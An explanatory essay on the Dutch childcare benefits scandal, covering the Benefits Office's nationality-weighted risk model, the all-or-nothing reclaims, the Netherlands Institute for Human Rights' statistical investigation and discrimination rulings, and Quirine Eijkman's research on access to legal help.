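# Quirine Eijkman and the lessons of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal for algorithmic government

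## The childcare benefits scandal and who Quirine Eijkman is

Quirine Eijkman is a Dutch human rights lawyer and professor of Access to Justice, which studies whether people with legal problems can in practice get information, help and a fair remedy. Her staff page, HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *Quirine Eijkman*, lists a law degree from VU Amsterdam and a 2007 doctorate from Utrecht University on public security, police reform and human rights in Costa Rica. It also lists a post as head of political affairs and press information at Amnesty International Netherlands, and research and teaching on security at Leiden University. The Dutch cabinet had appointed her deputy president of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, here "the Institute") by May 2017, when the Netherlands Helsinki Committee (2017) announced the appointment. The Institute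 advises government, investigates, and gives non-binding rulings on discrimination complaints. Eijkman was responsible for research and advice. The title alone does not identify her, because the Institute had two deputy presidents; Jan-Peter Loof was one in 2022. The staff page lists Eijkman as a former deputy president but gives no end date.

The childcare benefits scandal, in Dutch the *toeslagenaffaire*, came to light in the years after that appointment. The Benefits Office (Belastingdienst/Toeslagen), the part of the Dutch Tax Administration that paid and checked childcare benefits, had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed the money. A discriminatory algorithm played a part, and many accounts present it as what ruined families, but the rules that turned a routine check into a ruinous debt did not depend on a computer.

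### From advance payment to debt

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% for the poorest households and 33.3% for the richest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The Benefits Office pays in advance, based on the parents' own figures, and settles the exact amount afterwards. By law it had to start paying within eight weeks, before it could check much. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the system as built largely on trust and therefore open to abuse.

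From 2011, politicians pressed for a harder line on fraud. The "Bulgarian fraud" added to that pressure. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The Benefits Office also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty International describes this as a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct.

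Officials could scrutinize a parent because a computer model gave the application a high score, or because they had a tip about the parent's childcare agency. They then asked for evidence, but often did not answer parents who wanted to know which document was missing or which figure was wrong. The Benefits Office could reclaim everything it had paid if one signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parent had paid their own share of the fees late or not in full.

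This was the "all-or-nothing" approach, and it was harder on poor families than on rich ones. In a hypothetical case, a poor family with a yearly childcare bill of €15,000 and a 96% benefit rate would receive €14,400 and owe the other €600 itself. If it failed to pay part of that €600, it could lose the whole €14,400. A rich family with the same bill that also failed to pay part of its share would have to return about €5,000.

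A family in debt to the tax authorities would normally ask to pay in instalments. But if a parent with a fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the Benefits Office by default added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether there had been any intent. This label ruled out a payment plan, so the parent had to repay the whole sum at once. According to Amnesty International, debt, lost jobs, evictions, illness and divorce followed for families.

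Appeals offered these parents little help, because for years the administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing reading, although the statute did not require it. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, found that judges had reasoned away the general principles of good administration until October 2019. Of these principles, the parents most needed proportionality, the idea that a penalty should fit the fault.

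### The risk classification model

The Benefits Office began to use its risk classification model in 2013. The stated purpose was to catch mistakes while the benefit was still an advance, so that parents would not face a large repayment at the end of the year. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens demanded the documentation, inspected the systems and questioned staff, and its report is still the main source on how the model worked.

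Staff trained the model on past applications that the office regarded as correct or incorrect. The training produced a scorecard of several dozen indicators, each with a number of points. One indicator was the distance between the home and the childcare location. Every month the software added up the points for each new application or change and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher its score, and no single indicator could produce a high score. The model was "self-learning" in that staff kept adding new examples, which could add or remove indicators or change their weights. A model of this kind also reproduces any bias in the old decisions, a general risk that Amnesty International stresses.

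Low-scoring applications went through automatically. Accounts differ on how the others were selected for review. A staff member told the data protection authority that reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The Benefits Office said that reviewers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that threshold. Either way, a high score held back the draft decision, which could delay payment, and usually led to a letter asking the parent for evidence.

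The reviewer knew that the system had picked a case but could not see which indicators had produced the score. A reviewer who cannot see that foreign citizenship raised a score cannot discount that factor or tell the parent what the suspicion is. According to Amnesty International, the same reviewer could then label the parent a fraudster, however small the error.

If the staff member's figure of 100 applications a month is right, the model sent about 1,200 a year to reviewers, out of some 583,000 households receiving the benefit. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. On those numbers, the model cannot account for most of them, though the 0.8 rule may have brought in more than 100 cases a month. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important aspect of the affair and does not blame it for all the harm.

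### What the model knew about nationality

The algorithm's only nationality indicator recorded whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. It counted a person with both a Dutch and a Turkish passport as Dutch, so the common claim that the algorithm singled out people with dual nationality is wrong. The indicator did not distinguish between applicants without Dutch citizenship, so a German and a Ghanaian got the same value.

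Not being Dutch raised the score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduced a fragment of the scorecard from May 2018 in which the two values for citizenship are nine points apart. The fragment leaves out the other indicators, so it does not show how heavily citizenship weighed. The authority could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the Tax Administration said it had been in use since 2013. The indicator dropped out because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone removed it on principle.

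When Amnesty International put its findings to the Dutch government in 2021, the government replied that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. The distinction does not hold up, since filling in "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" requires looking at someone's nationality. The reply was also hard to reconcile with the government's earlier position, because the state secretary for finance had endorsed the data protection authority's conclusions in July 2020, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) confirms.

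### Dual nationality and the manual fraud hunt

Until January 2014, the municipal population register passed on both nationalities of Dutch citizens who had two. Its successor passes on only the Dutch one, but the Benefits Office kept the old entries. In May 2018, the office's main system still held two nationalities for 1.4 million people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office did not need a Dutch applicant's second nationality for any of its tasks.

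Officials investigating organised fraud searched these data manually. The Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a joint team within the Tax Administration that started in 2013, pursued people suspected of organising fraud for others, often the owners of childcare agencies. When a tip came in, staff queried the databases for details of every parent connected with it, and the standard request had fields for two nationalities. From 2014 they summarised the results in a "quick scan" with a table of nationalities. They reasoned that a group that shared a family, neighbourhood or nationality might point to organised abuse. The data protection authority found no evidence that the table had ever helped an investigation.

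Officials went further in two cases from 2014. In the case they named Arena, the Tax Administration had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns had been filed from an internet address that it linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The Benefits Office then pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality, including dual nationals, who had recently applied for a benefit. The search returned 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The quick scan did not establish a link between nationality and abuse, and its compilers thought location was the more likely connection. In the other case, Beilen, two citizen service numbers from an old fraud investigation had become active again. Officials listed all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the preceding months, rated 246 of them as risky and decided to write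 to them.

CAF staff investigated manually, but they sometimes looked up the model's risk scores for the parents named in a tip to see whether many were high. Citizenship was one of the factors in those scores. The Tax Administration maintained that the scores never decided which cases CAF took on.

### Was it discrimination, and was it racial?

People confuse several terms in the public debate. Risk profiling means selecting people for checks based on characteristics thought to predict rule-breaking, with or without a computer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines "profiling" more narrowly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or behaviour. The regulation permits this, but restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that the model did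 not make such decisions, because an official reviewed the high-scoring applications.

Discrimination is unequal treatment without adequate justification. It is direct when it is based on a protected characteristic, such as race, and indirect when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient reason. The rule may rely on a neutral-looking trait, such as a postcode, that serves as a proxy because it correlates with the protected characteristic.

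The data protection authority found that the Benefits Office's model treated comparable applicants differently, put some at a disadvantage, and did so without justification. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be checked manually. Citizenship was a poor guide to entitlement, because EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and holders of a valid residence permit can also claim the benefit. An indicator for lawful residence would have served the purpose with less harm. The authority also found the queries used to look for fraud discriminatory. It judged the searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians most severely, since only "very weighty reasons" could have justified singling out one nationality.

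The authority stopped short of finding racial discrimination. The Benefits Office held no data on race or ethnic origin, and the authority could not establish that officials had meant to distinguish by race or could have foreseen that they were doing so. Amnesty International disagrees and calls the model racial profiling. It argues that European courts treat common nationality as one of the things that make up an ethnic group, so scoring people by nationality treats them differently by ethnicity.

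The main issue is how closely nationality corresponds to ethnicity in a given use. The correspondence is much closer in a search for all Ghanaians than in a yes/no question that groups Germans with Ghanaians. Amnesty International's strongest evidence also comes from the manual work, in which officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean are generally Dutch citizens, so the model's indicator would have counted in their favour. The Institute later examined the question of race using its own statistics.

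### Exposure and political reckoning

In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the Tax Administration kept parents' second nationality in an Excel file, according to the tax publisher Nextens. A day nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign descent. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received its first tip in April 2017. That July the Tax Administration assured the regulator in writing that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the Benefits Office withdrew those assurances in April 2019.

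In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on a few hundred families whose childcare benefit the tax office had stopped and reclaimed. Officials treated the case as isolated. In November 2019 a government advisory committee concluded that the office had been institutionally biased, and by March 2020 further reports had shown that many more families were affected.

The parliamentary committee delivered *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed cabinet and parliament for passing a very strict law without a hardship clause, and the courts for neglecting their task of protecting individuals. It also blamed the Ministry of Finance for running the benefit as a mass process, judging parents in groups and treating mistakes as fraud. The Tweede Kamer had left blacklists and risk profiles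 containing nationality out of the committee's remit, partly because the data protection authority had already investigated the use of nationality. The report therefore barely covers the algorithm, but this doesn't show that the algorithm was harmless.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021. It admitted that parents with a foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to be investigated. In November, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) followed up its report by fining the minister of finance €2.75 million, the trade publication Computable reported.

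A full parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services re-examined the affair and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. The committee found that the legislature, the government and the courts had all lost sight of people and the law, wrecking lives, and warned that this could happen again.

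## Eijkman on access to justice, accountability and redress

Parents who lost their childcare benefit could object to the decision and then go to court. Eijkman studies whether people can use such rights in practice. She does not appear to have commented on the scandal on her own in any interview, column or hearing, and her only text that deals with its victims is a 2024 report on legal help, written with two colleagues. When the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, asked the Institute why discrimination persists despite the laws against it, its chair, Jacobine Geel, and Jan-Peter Loof answered. Eijkman's views on what people need when government wrongs them therefore have to be drawn from her academic work.

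### The 2017 lecture

Eijkman gave her public lecture as professor in Utrecht, *Toegang tot het recht gaat glocal* ("Access to justice goes glocal"), on 9 February 2017 (Eijkman, 2017). The data protection authority received its first tip about the Benefits Office two months later, and the scandal became a national affair after that. Eijkman described several difficulties that parents in the scandal faced, although she did not discuss childcare benefits. The title draws on "glocalisation", a concept she took from the sociologist Roland Robertson for the way global developments, such as human rights treaties and digitalisation, mix with local practice.

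Eijkman observed that Dutch debate about access to justice tends to focus on courts, with topics such as cuts to legal aid, higher court fees and easier access to a local judge. Her own concept also includes knowing that you may complain, being able to file the complaint, and settling a dispute through an ombudsman or a mediator. She built on Mauro Cappelletti and Bryant Garth, who introduced the concept in the 1970s and held that everyone must be able to use the legal system and that its outcomes must be just for the individual and for society. By this definition, a parent in the benefits scandal who got a hearing but lost under the all-or-nothing rule did not have access to justice, because the outcome was unjust.

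Dutch policy increasingly expected people to solve their own legal problems, and Eijkman asked whether this self-reliance was a fiction. A self-reliant person must recognise that an everyday problem has a legal side, know where to find help, and have the confidence and ability to act. Some researchers call this "legal capability". Seeking justice usually means describing the grievance in writing or online, which is hard for the 1.3 million people in the Netherlands with low literacy. Eijkman cited a survey which found that the average Dutch person managed reasonably well. But people on middle incomes could get stuck too, because they often had slightly too much money to qualify for subsidised legal aid and could not easily afford a long case.

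Digital services made it harder for some people to seek redress. In one of Eijkman's examples, a private consultant working for a municipality reduces someone's support for specialist daytime activities. It may be unclear who formally took the decision, and a person without digital skills cannot look up how to complain about it. Eijkman thought artificial intelligence might eventually make the law cheaper and easier to use. She also warned, in a single sentence, that automated or semi-automated decisions based on algorithms can do real harm to people. She was writing about online services that operate across borders, so calling the warning a prediction of the scandal would overstate it.

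In another example, a municipality refuses a promoter a permit for a martial arts gala because it sees a risk of crime. It relies on advice from Bureau Bibob, a government office that screens applicants. The promoter can object, but will find it hard to contest the reasons for the refusal, because the municipality is responsible for a decision that other officials have in effect made. Parents with a high risk score had a similar problem, because the reviewer who asked them for evidence could not see why the software had picked their case.

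Eijkman expected a lot from local help but had reservations. Since 2015 Dutch municipalities have been responsible for social support, youth services and helping people with disabilities find work, and residents often deal with them through neighbourhood teams. The social workers and volunteers in these teams act as gatekeepers, who can show someone how to file a complaint or suggest mediation and steer them away from a formal procedure. Information they pass on can even lead to someone being forced out of social housing. Eijkman therefore wanted to know whether the professionals knew enough law and understood the legal consequences of what they did.

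Eijkman asked government for rules that people can understand and for more support for those who have to stand up for themselves. She criticised the special measures that local authorities take against people they regard as a risk, such as potential violent extremists or people who cause a nuisance. The authorities did not always tell these people clearly what was going on, and the legal basis was sometimes vague. Those affected had some procedural safeguards but little influence on the substance of the measures.

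In the lecture, Eijkman set out a research programme and supported it mostly with examples and other people's studies. Her group's figures on the supply of legal help came later.

### From the first conversation to the courtroom

In *Onderzoek naar toegankelijke (rechts)hulp*, published in the journal *Justitiële verkenningen*, Eijkman and van Eijk (2024) described how a practical difficulty can keep someone out of court. Many people, especially in vulnerable groups, depend on frontline help, which is information and advice close to home from providers such as the Juridisch Loket, a national legal advice service, and municipal social counsellors. Lawyers come in at the next stage, when a case needs someone to conduct the procedure. People who speak little Dutch or have few digital skills may not reach frontline help, and then nobody refers them to a lawyer or a court, however good their case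 is. Judges will rarely notice this, because they only meet the people who got through.

Eijkman and van Eijk based their argument on recent empirical research into access to legal help. Eijkman had done similar research before. *Social support and access to justice at the kitchen table* (Claessen and Eijkman, 2022) assessed the legal capabilities of social care professionals, who visit residents at home to find out what support they need. The study addressed the concern about gatekeepers from the lecture.

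### Fewer help points where more victims live

The report that mentions the scandal, *Eerstelijns sociaaljuridische ondersteuning in Nederland* (Lamkaddem, van Eijk and Eijkman, September 2024), examined whether municipalities offer free legal help where residents need it. Divosa, an association of managers in municipal social services, commissioned the study. The researchers combined a 2023 inventory of physical help points with data on each municipality, including its population, household debt, social assistance claimants and recognised victims of the scandal. They expected more help points where there were more victims.

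They found instead that municipalities with relatively more victims had fewer help points when the other characteristics were held constant. These municipalities also had fewer help points that dealt with debt, which surprised the researchers, given how many victims had fallen into debt. The result held when they corrected for the victims' ages. The findings on the range of help were less clear. One analysis showed slightly more subjects covered where there were more victims, but the statistical evidence was weak.

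Lamkaddem and colleagues then raised the more disturbing possibility that a lack of legal help might have produced more victims in the first place. They acknowledge that their data, which come from a single moment, cannot settle this, and they call for studies that follow people over time or interview them. Another reason for caution is that the inventory describes 2023, whereas the Benefits Office did most of the damage before 2020, and a municipality's help points may have opened or closed in between. The inventory may also be incomplete, because its compilers relied mainly on what they could find online.

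The recommendations are about the supply of help. Lamkaddem and colleagues want a better and more systematic record of what residents need in each municipality, preferably based on who uses the help and what results it has. They also want national direction and monitoring, so that access does not depend on where someone lives. They do not say who should be held accountable for the scandal or what compensation the victims should get.

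Members of parliament took up the findings quickly. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the government said that the study alone did not prove legal inequality, but that it gave extra reason to discuss how to match help to need. That is a fair reading, since the study found correlations. The MP Lahlah and the state secretary for justice, Struycken, returned to the subject in March 2025 in a written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Lahlah (GroenLinks-PvdA)* (Lahlah and Struycken, 2025). Lahlah's question included the claim that poorer municipalities have less legal help, which simplifies the results. Residents' wealth had no link with the number of help points, although wealthier municipalities offered help on a wider range of subjects.

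Struycken said he was exploring a nationwide network of social and legal help and hoped to appoint someone to prepare it before the summer. He also confirmed that the government had never defined a sufficient supply of legal aid. Lahlah pointed out that overworked legal aid lawyers were turning down compensation cases for victims of the benefits scandal. Struycken called it worrying when people cannot get justice, and said that someone who cannot find a lawyer can ask the dean of the bar to assign one.

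The dean can assign a lawyer only if one is available. In the same month, investigative journalists mapped the supply of lawyers. Arnoldy, van der Beek and colleagues, in *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar de gaten in de rechtsbescherming*, counted four social security lawyers in the Achterhoek, a rural region in the east, for 97,990 residents with a right to subsidised legal aid, or almost 24,500 residents per lawyer. This understates the shortage, because the count includes lawyers who take only a few subsidised cases a year.

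Three ministries and the association of municipalities asked Lilian Marijnissen to prepare the network. In 2026 she presented an interim report with ten possible solutions. She describes social, legal and financial help as a basic service and a permanent form of countervailing power.

### What better legal help could have changed

Eijkman has not applied her argument to the parents' cases in any detail. The argument works best for the period before a dispute began. Applicants easily made mistakes, and the system carried incorrect data over from year to year, according to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*. An adviser could have corrected an income estimate, spotted a missing signature or warned a parent to pay their own share of the fees on time. Under the all-or-nothing rule, any of these could have saved a family thousands of euros. But when the office settled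 the final amounts in 2008, it found that half of all applicants had received too much. The fault behind so many errors lay in the design of the benefit, and advisers could only have softened the effects.

Help was much less useful once officials had labelled a parent a fraudster. According to a November 2021 lecture that the Nationaal Archief put online, no second official checked the label, and staff brushed off parents who phoned or came to the counter, on the theory that fraudsters should not be given useful information. The fraud team also handled the parents' objections and rejected them automatically. An adviser could have made sure that a parent objected in time, which preserved the right to go to court, but the team would have rejected even a perfect objection.

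Many parents who went to court later withdrew their appeals. Schuurmans (2021), a Leiden law professor, discussed figures from the courts' own review of their benefits cases. Parents withdrew the appeal before the hearing in 21.2% of these cases, and at the hearing or afterwards in another 5.1%. Some may have withdrawn because the office gave in. Others may have had a good case but no one to tell them so. The legal aid system used a self-reliance test, which assumed that people could first turn to a frontline service, such as a social counsellor. Eijkman had questioned this kind of assumption in 2017. The test did not work as intended, and some parents went without the legal support that their cases turned out to need.

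The Tax Administration also withheld information from the judges that would have helped parents who persisted. A lawyer could sometimes have supplied it if the client had kept copies. But until October 2019 the courts accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent who had missed a payment would probably have lost even with an excellent lawyer. This is the strongest objection to treating the scandal as a shortage of legal help. Still, courts change their case law only when someone brings them a case, and the change in 2019 depended on parents who were still litigating.

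Help points might also have noticed that something was wrong with the system as a whole. A counsellor with thirty clients who had received baffling letters would have seen a pattern that wasn't visible from one parent's letter. The childminding agency in Eindhoven and the day nursery in Almere raised the alarm because they dealt with many affected parents. Marijnissen's idea of countervailing power makes most sense here, provided that advisers pool what they see and someone in government listens.

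An adviser or lawyer was unlikely to discover that the risk model used citizenship, because parents received a request for evidence and never saw the scorecard. Finding out required the power to demand the model's documentation and compare how the office had treated different groups of applicants.

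## The Institute's investigation of the Benefits Office and the question of redress

Parents began to complain in December 2020 that the Benefits Office had discriminated against them, and the Institute then used its power to demand the office's data. The government encouraged others to come forward. By February 2021 the Institute had received 35 reports, according to NL Times' *35 discrimination reports filed against Tax Authority* (2021), and the government had set aside €300,000 a year for two years so that the Institute could hire staff to handle them.

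### Why parents could hardly prove it alone

In *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a summary of its investigation, the Institute described the difficulty parents faced. The office did not state in its decisions how it had selected a parent for a check. In an appeal, an administrative judge looks mainly at the written reasons for the decision, not at whether officials selected people unfairly earlier. Some parents may have seen their own file, from which they could often tell that a check had taken place, but not what had prompted it.

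An earlier case indicates what evidence a complainant needs. In 2016, four men of Somali and Ethiopian descent suspected that a municipality had investigated their social assistance because of their origins. The Institute rejected three of the complaints but upheld the fourth because an investigator had written that some Somalis claimed Dutch benefits while living in England. A parent singled out by a risk score had no such written statement to use as evidence.

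The Institute also had to establish that it could hear the complaints. The General Equal Treatment Act (Algemene wet gelijke behandeling) mainly covers work, goods and services, and most one-sided government decisions fall outside it. Social protection, which includes childcare benefit, is an exception, but there the act prohibits only discrimination by race. The data protection authority had found discrimination by nationality and not by race. If the Institute had reached the same conclusion, it could not have heard the parents' complaints.

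"Race" has a broad meaning in the act and includes descent and national or ethnic origin, but people of foreign descent are not one ethnic group. The Institute relied on *Biao v Denmark*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a Danish law indirectly disadvantaged citizens of foreign ethnic origin by favouring people who had been citizens for at least 28 years. Two later judgments by the Court of Justice of the European Union support the opposite conclusion. They concerned rules that distinguished citizens of EU and EFTA countries from everyone else, and the court found no racial discrimination because the rules did not single out a particular ethnic group.

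The Institute replied that those cases compared different groups, and that the Dutch legislature intended to give more protection than the EU minimum. The second reply is stronger, because neither "foreigners" nor "non-Europeans" are a particular ethnic group.

### Who counted as foreign, and what the Institute compared

In September 2022 the Institute published its preliminary investigation, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. It covered everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) or 2018 (664,036 people). Many of the complaints and earlier reports concerned 2014. The Institute chose 2018 as a control year because it was the last full year before the courts abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

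The Institute counted recipients as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or if they had immigrated after 1 January 1989. It inferred immigration from the date of a person's citizen service number, corrected for their date of birth. The immigration criterion covered people who had become Dutch but whom an official might still take for foreigners, for instance because of their name. It also covered people who had moved from the Dutch Caribbean, whom the risk model's citizenship indicator classified as Dutch.

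Someone who had come from Suriname in 1975 and held only a Dutch passport counted as being of Dutch descent. Nextens reported that, according to Statistics Netherlands, Surinamese and Caribbean parents were the most frequent victims of the scandal. Placing some of them in the Dutch group probably reduced the measured gap.

The Institute examined four kinds of check:

- selection by the risk classification model;
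- the "high benefit, high risk" rule, which automatically picked out large benefits;
- CAF fraud investigations;
- checks when the office settled the final amount.

It also looked at who had received the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and who was in the Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening (FSV), a Tax Administration blacklist of people flagged for possible fraud.

It took the Institute about five months to get the first set of data and roughly as long to get the second, according to an article published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The Institute's researchers had to analyse the data on the Tax Administration's laptops.

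### What "two times" and "eight times" measure

The percentages below are for 2014.

| Check or measure | Foreign descent | Dutch descent | Ratio 2014 | Ratio 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of check together | 21.38% | 11.03% | 2.19 | 1.33 |
| Check at final settlement | 16.56% | 10.37% | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Risk classification model | 2.69% | 0.33% | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "High benefit, high risk" rule | 2.63% | 0.48% | 5.60 | 3.52 |
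| CAF investigation | 1.05% | 0.07% | 16.10 | abolished |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 3.25% | 0.48% | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV blacklist | 7.82% | 1.59% | 5.25 | 3.90 |

Most of the ratios are odds ratios. The Institute calculated each group's odds by dividing the number of people who had been checked by the number who had not, then divided one group's odds by the other's. The figures for final settlement are simple ratios of the percentages. The two methods give almost the same answer when few people are checked, but they differ a little for all checks together, where the odds ratio is 2.19 and the simple ratio (21.38% to 11.03%) is 1.94.

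NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* gave both figures that became well known. "Up to two times" refers to a parent's chance of undergoing any of the four kinds of check in 2014. "Eight times" refers only to selection by the risk model that year. Nextens wrongly presented the second figure as a parent's overall chance of being seen as a potential fraudster. The model selected about one in 37 recipients of foreign descent and one in 300 of Dutch descent, but rates for the much more common checks at final settlement differed far less between the two groups.

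Even if the model had selected only 0.33% of all recipients, it would have selected more than 1,700 people in 2014. One staff member's figure of 100 applications a month, or 1,200 a year, must therefore be too low for that year.

The label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" did more damage than a check. Some 25,000 to 35,000 people received it between 2012 and 2019, and a later sample suggested that it was unjustified in 94% of cases. The Institute, which describes the label's effect a little less harshly than Amnesty International does, says parents could still repay in 24 monthly instalments but could not get a plan based on what they could afford. The figures for the label are less certain than those for the checks because the Institute had to search for the label in officials' free-text notes. The Institute also could not tell whether a registration on the blacklist had anything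 to do with childcare benefit.

### From statistics to a presumption

To test other explanations, the Institute compared the groups again within each type of childcare, for men and women separately, and by number of children. The gap remained. Among parents with more than two children, for example, the Benefits Office checked 35% of those of foreign descent in 2014, against 19% of those of Dutch descent. But the Institute looked at these factors one at a time and did not control for income. This omission is serious because poorer families receive larger benefits, and the office deliberately checked large benefits.

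The gap matters less for the legal question at this stage. Under European case law, statistics can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination if a practice affects a considerably larger percentage of one group, or if a smaller difference persists over a long period. The complainant does not have to show why the difference exists or that anyone intended it. The accused body can then rebut the presumption by proving that the difference comes from factors unconnected with descent. Income would be a weak defence if people of foreign descent are poorer on average, because the office would still have to justify a practice that affected them more.

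The courts have not said how large a "considerable" difference must be. The Institute imagined a population split equally between people of Dutch and foreign descent. At a ratio of 3.52, the lowest it found apart from the settlement checks, 78 of every 100 people selected would be of foreign descent, which it judged to be a considerable difference. In the real population, its figures imply that people of foreign descent were about 15% of recipients in 2018 and roughly 39% of those selected by the "high benefit, high risk" rule. The gap was smaller in the settlement checks, where the Institute relied on the fact that it persisted.

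The Institute concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination in every individual case before it. The Benefits Office then had to prove that it had not discriminated, or that it had an objective justification.

### The cabinet's doubts

The cabinet replied in November 2022 in a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën. It questioned whether the Institute had taken enough account of the make-up of benefit recipients as a group. It also said that the Benefits Office held no information on ethnicity or descent, could not reproduce the analysis and had not actively selected people on those grounds.

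The missing data on income give the first point some support. In the same letter, the cabinet acknowledged that people on low incomes and single people had also been more likely to face a manual check. But the law required the office to explain the difference. The relative size of the two groups cannot explain the difference either, because the Institute compared percentages within each group.

The point about missing data is weak. The Institute had built its groups from nationality, service numbers and dates of birth, all of which came from the Tax Administration, and the Benefits Office had itself reviewed the code. Indirect discrimination also does not require anyone to select people by descent on purpose. The cabinet had already conceded in May 2022 that institutional racism had occurred in this part of the office's work. It also promised that the office would adopt the Institute's rulings,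 although they are not binding. By then 70 people had asked for a ruling.

### The rulings

The Institute issued its first three rulings on 2 October 2023. Jan-Peter Loof, the deputy president who chaired the panel, later discussed them in an essay, *‘Toeslagenschandaal’ en ‘DUO-debacle’* (Loof, 2024). The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the office had selected these parents by neutral criteria. In two of the cases Loof discussed, the office had received signs of fraud by the people running the childcare organisation.

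The Institute then asked whether the indirect discrimination was justified. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. It also accepted the selection for checks, because a check only required a parent to supply information, sometimes for a second time. But the office had then punished mistakes without regard to the consequences. The Institute found this harshness disproportionate and, because it fell more often on parents of foreign descent, also indirect discrimination by race. On this reasoning, the same uneven selection might have been lawful if the consequences had been mild.

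Loof also criticised Amnesty International for suggesting that the victims of the scandal were victims of ethnic profiling. He agreed that the risk model discriminated directly by nationality. But he argued that it prevented excessive advances by checking applications early, and that the ruinous reclaims came from a separate process. The Institute's rulings do not settle whether he is right, because they concerned neutral criteria and the Institute did not have to judge the model's citizenship indicator.

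By November 2024 the Institute had issued six rulings, all with the same outcome. *Vragen van het lid Heite (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (Heite and Achahbar, 2024) is a written exchange about them between an MP, Heite, and the state secretary for finance, Achahbar. It followed a news report that the state was still fighting the parents' complaints. Achahbar replied that the office no longer always contested indirect discrimination, and had admitted it in the sixth case. The office still denied direct discrimination, and the Institute had agreed each time. The Institute had meanwhile extended the presumption to complaints about other years, and to parents with a foreign surname or a child of non-Dutch descent.

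Eijkman has no documented role in any of this. Without an end date for her term, it is unclear whether she was still in office when the Institute started the investigation in 2021, published it in 2022 or began issuing rulings in 2023.

### Should the Institute act as a judge?

A week after the investigation appeared, the columnist Paul Verburgt attacked this part of the Institute's work in *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen* (Verburgt, 2022). He argued that a parent who wins goes through a stressful procedure to get a ruling that binds nobody, and that the Institute cannot award compensation or return children taken from their parents by the authorities. He also objected that the accused body is named in public and cannot appeal. In his view, the Institute's members look partial because they take turns as judges while also advising and campaigning on human rights.

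The complaint about partiality is especially strong in the benefits cases because the Institute had gathered the evidence, chosen the groups and decided what counted as a considerable difference before it heard any of the parents. But outside experts had reviewed the investigation, and the office could contest the findings in every case. The outcomes also do not suggest a panel determined to find discrimination. The Institute rejected direct discrimination all six times and accepted the selection for checks in the cases that Loof discussed. Verburgt himself noted that only 57 of the Institute's 157 rulings in 2021 had found discrimination.

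He also conceded that parents gained something important, because they would no longer have to argue with the tax authorities about whether there had been discrimination. An ordinary appeal would rarely have settled that question. Verburgt wanted the Institute to give up its judging role only after it had finished the benefits cases.

### Fines, apologies and compensation

The data protection authority fined the finance minister in 2021. The junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, called the fine "very painful" and apologised again, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). The fine came out of public money and did not compensate any parent. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, also accused the Raad van State, the highest administrative court, of discrimination for upholding the Benefits Office's decisions,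 according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The court was about to publish a review of its own conduct.

Compensation did not depend on proof of discrimination. A 2020 decree in the Staatscourant (2020), the official gazette, covered parents affected by certain CAF investigations and others who could make a plausible case that the office had shown institutional bias against them. It excluded parents responsible for serious irregularities. The recovery organisation also checks each victim's file for signs of unequal treatment, so parents do not need a ruling from the Institute to be compensated. The Institute's procedure is for parents who suspect discrimination that does not appear in their file. Any extra payment after a ruling depends on the case.

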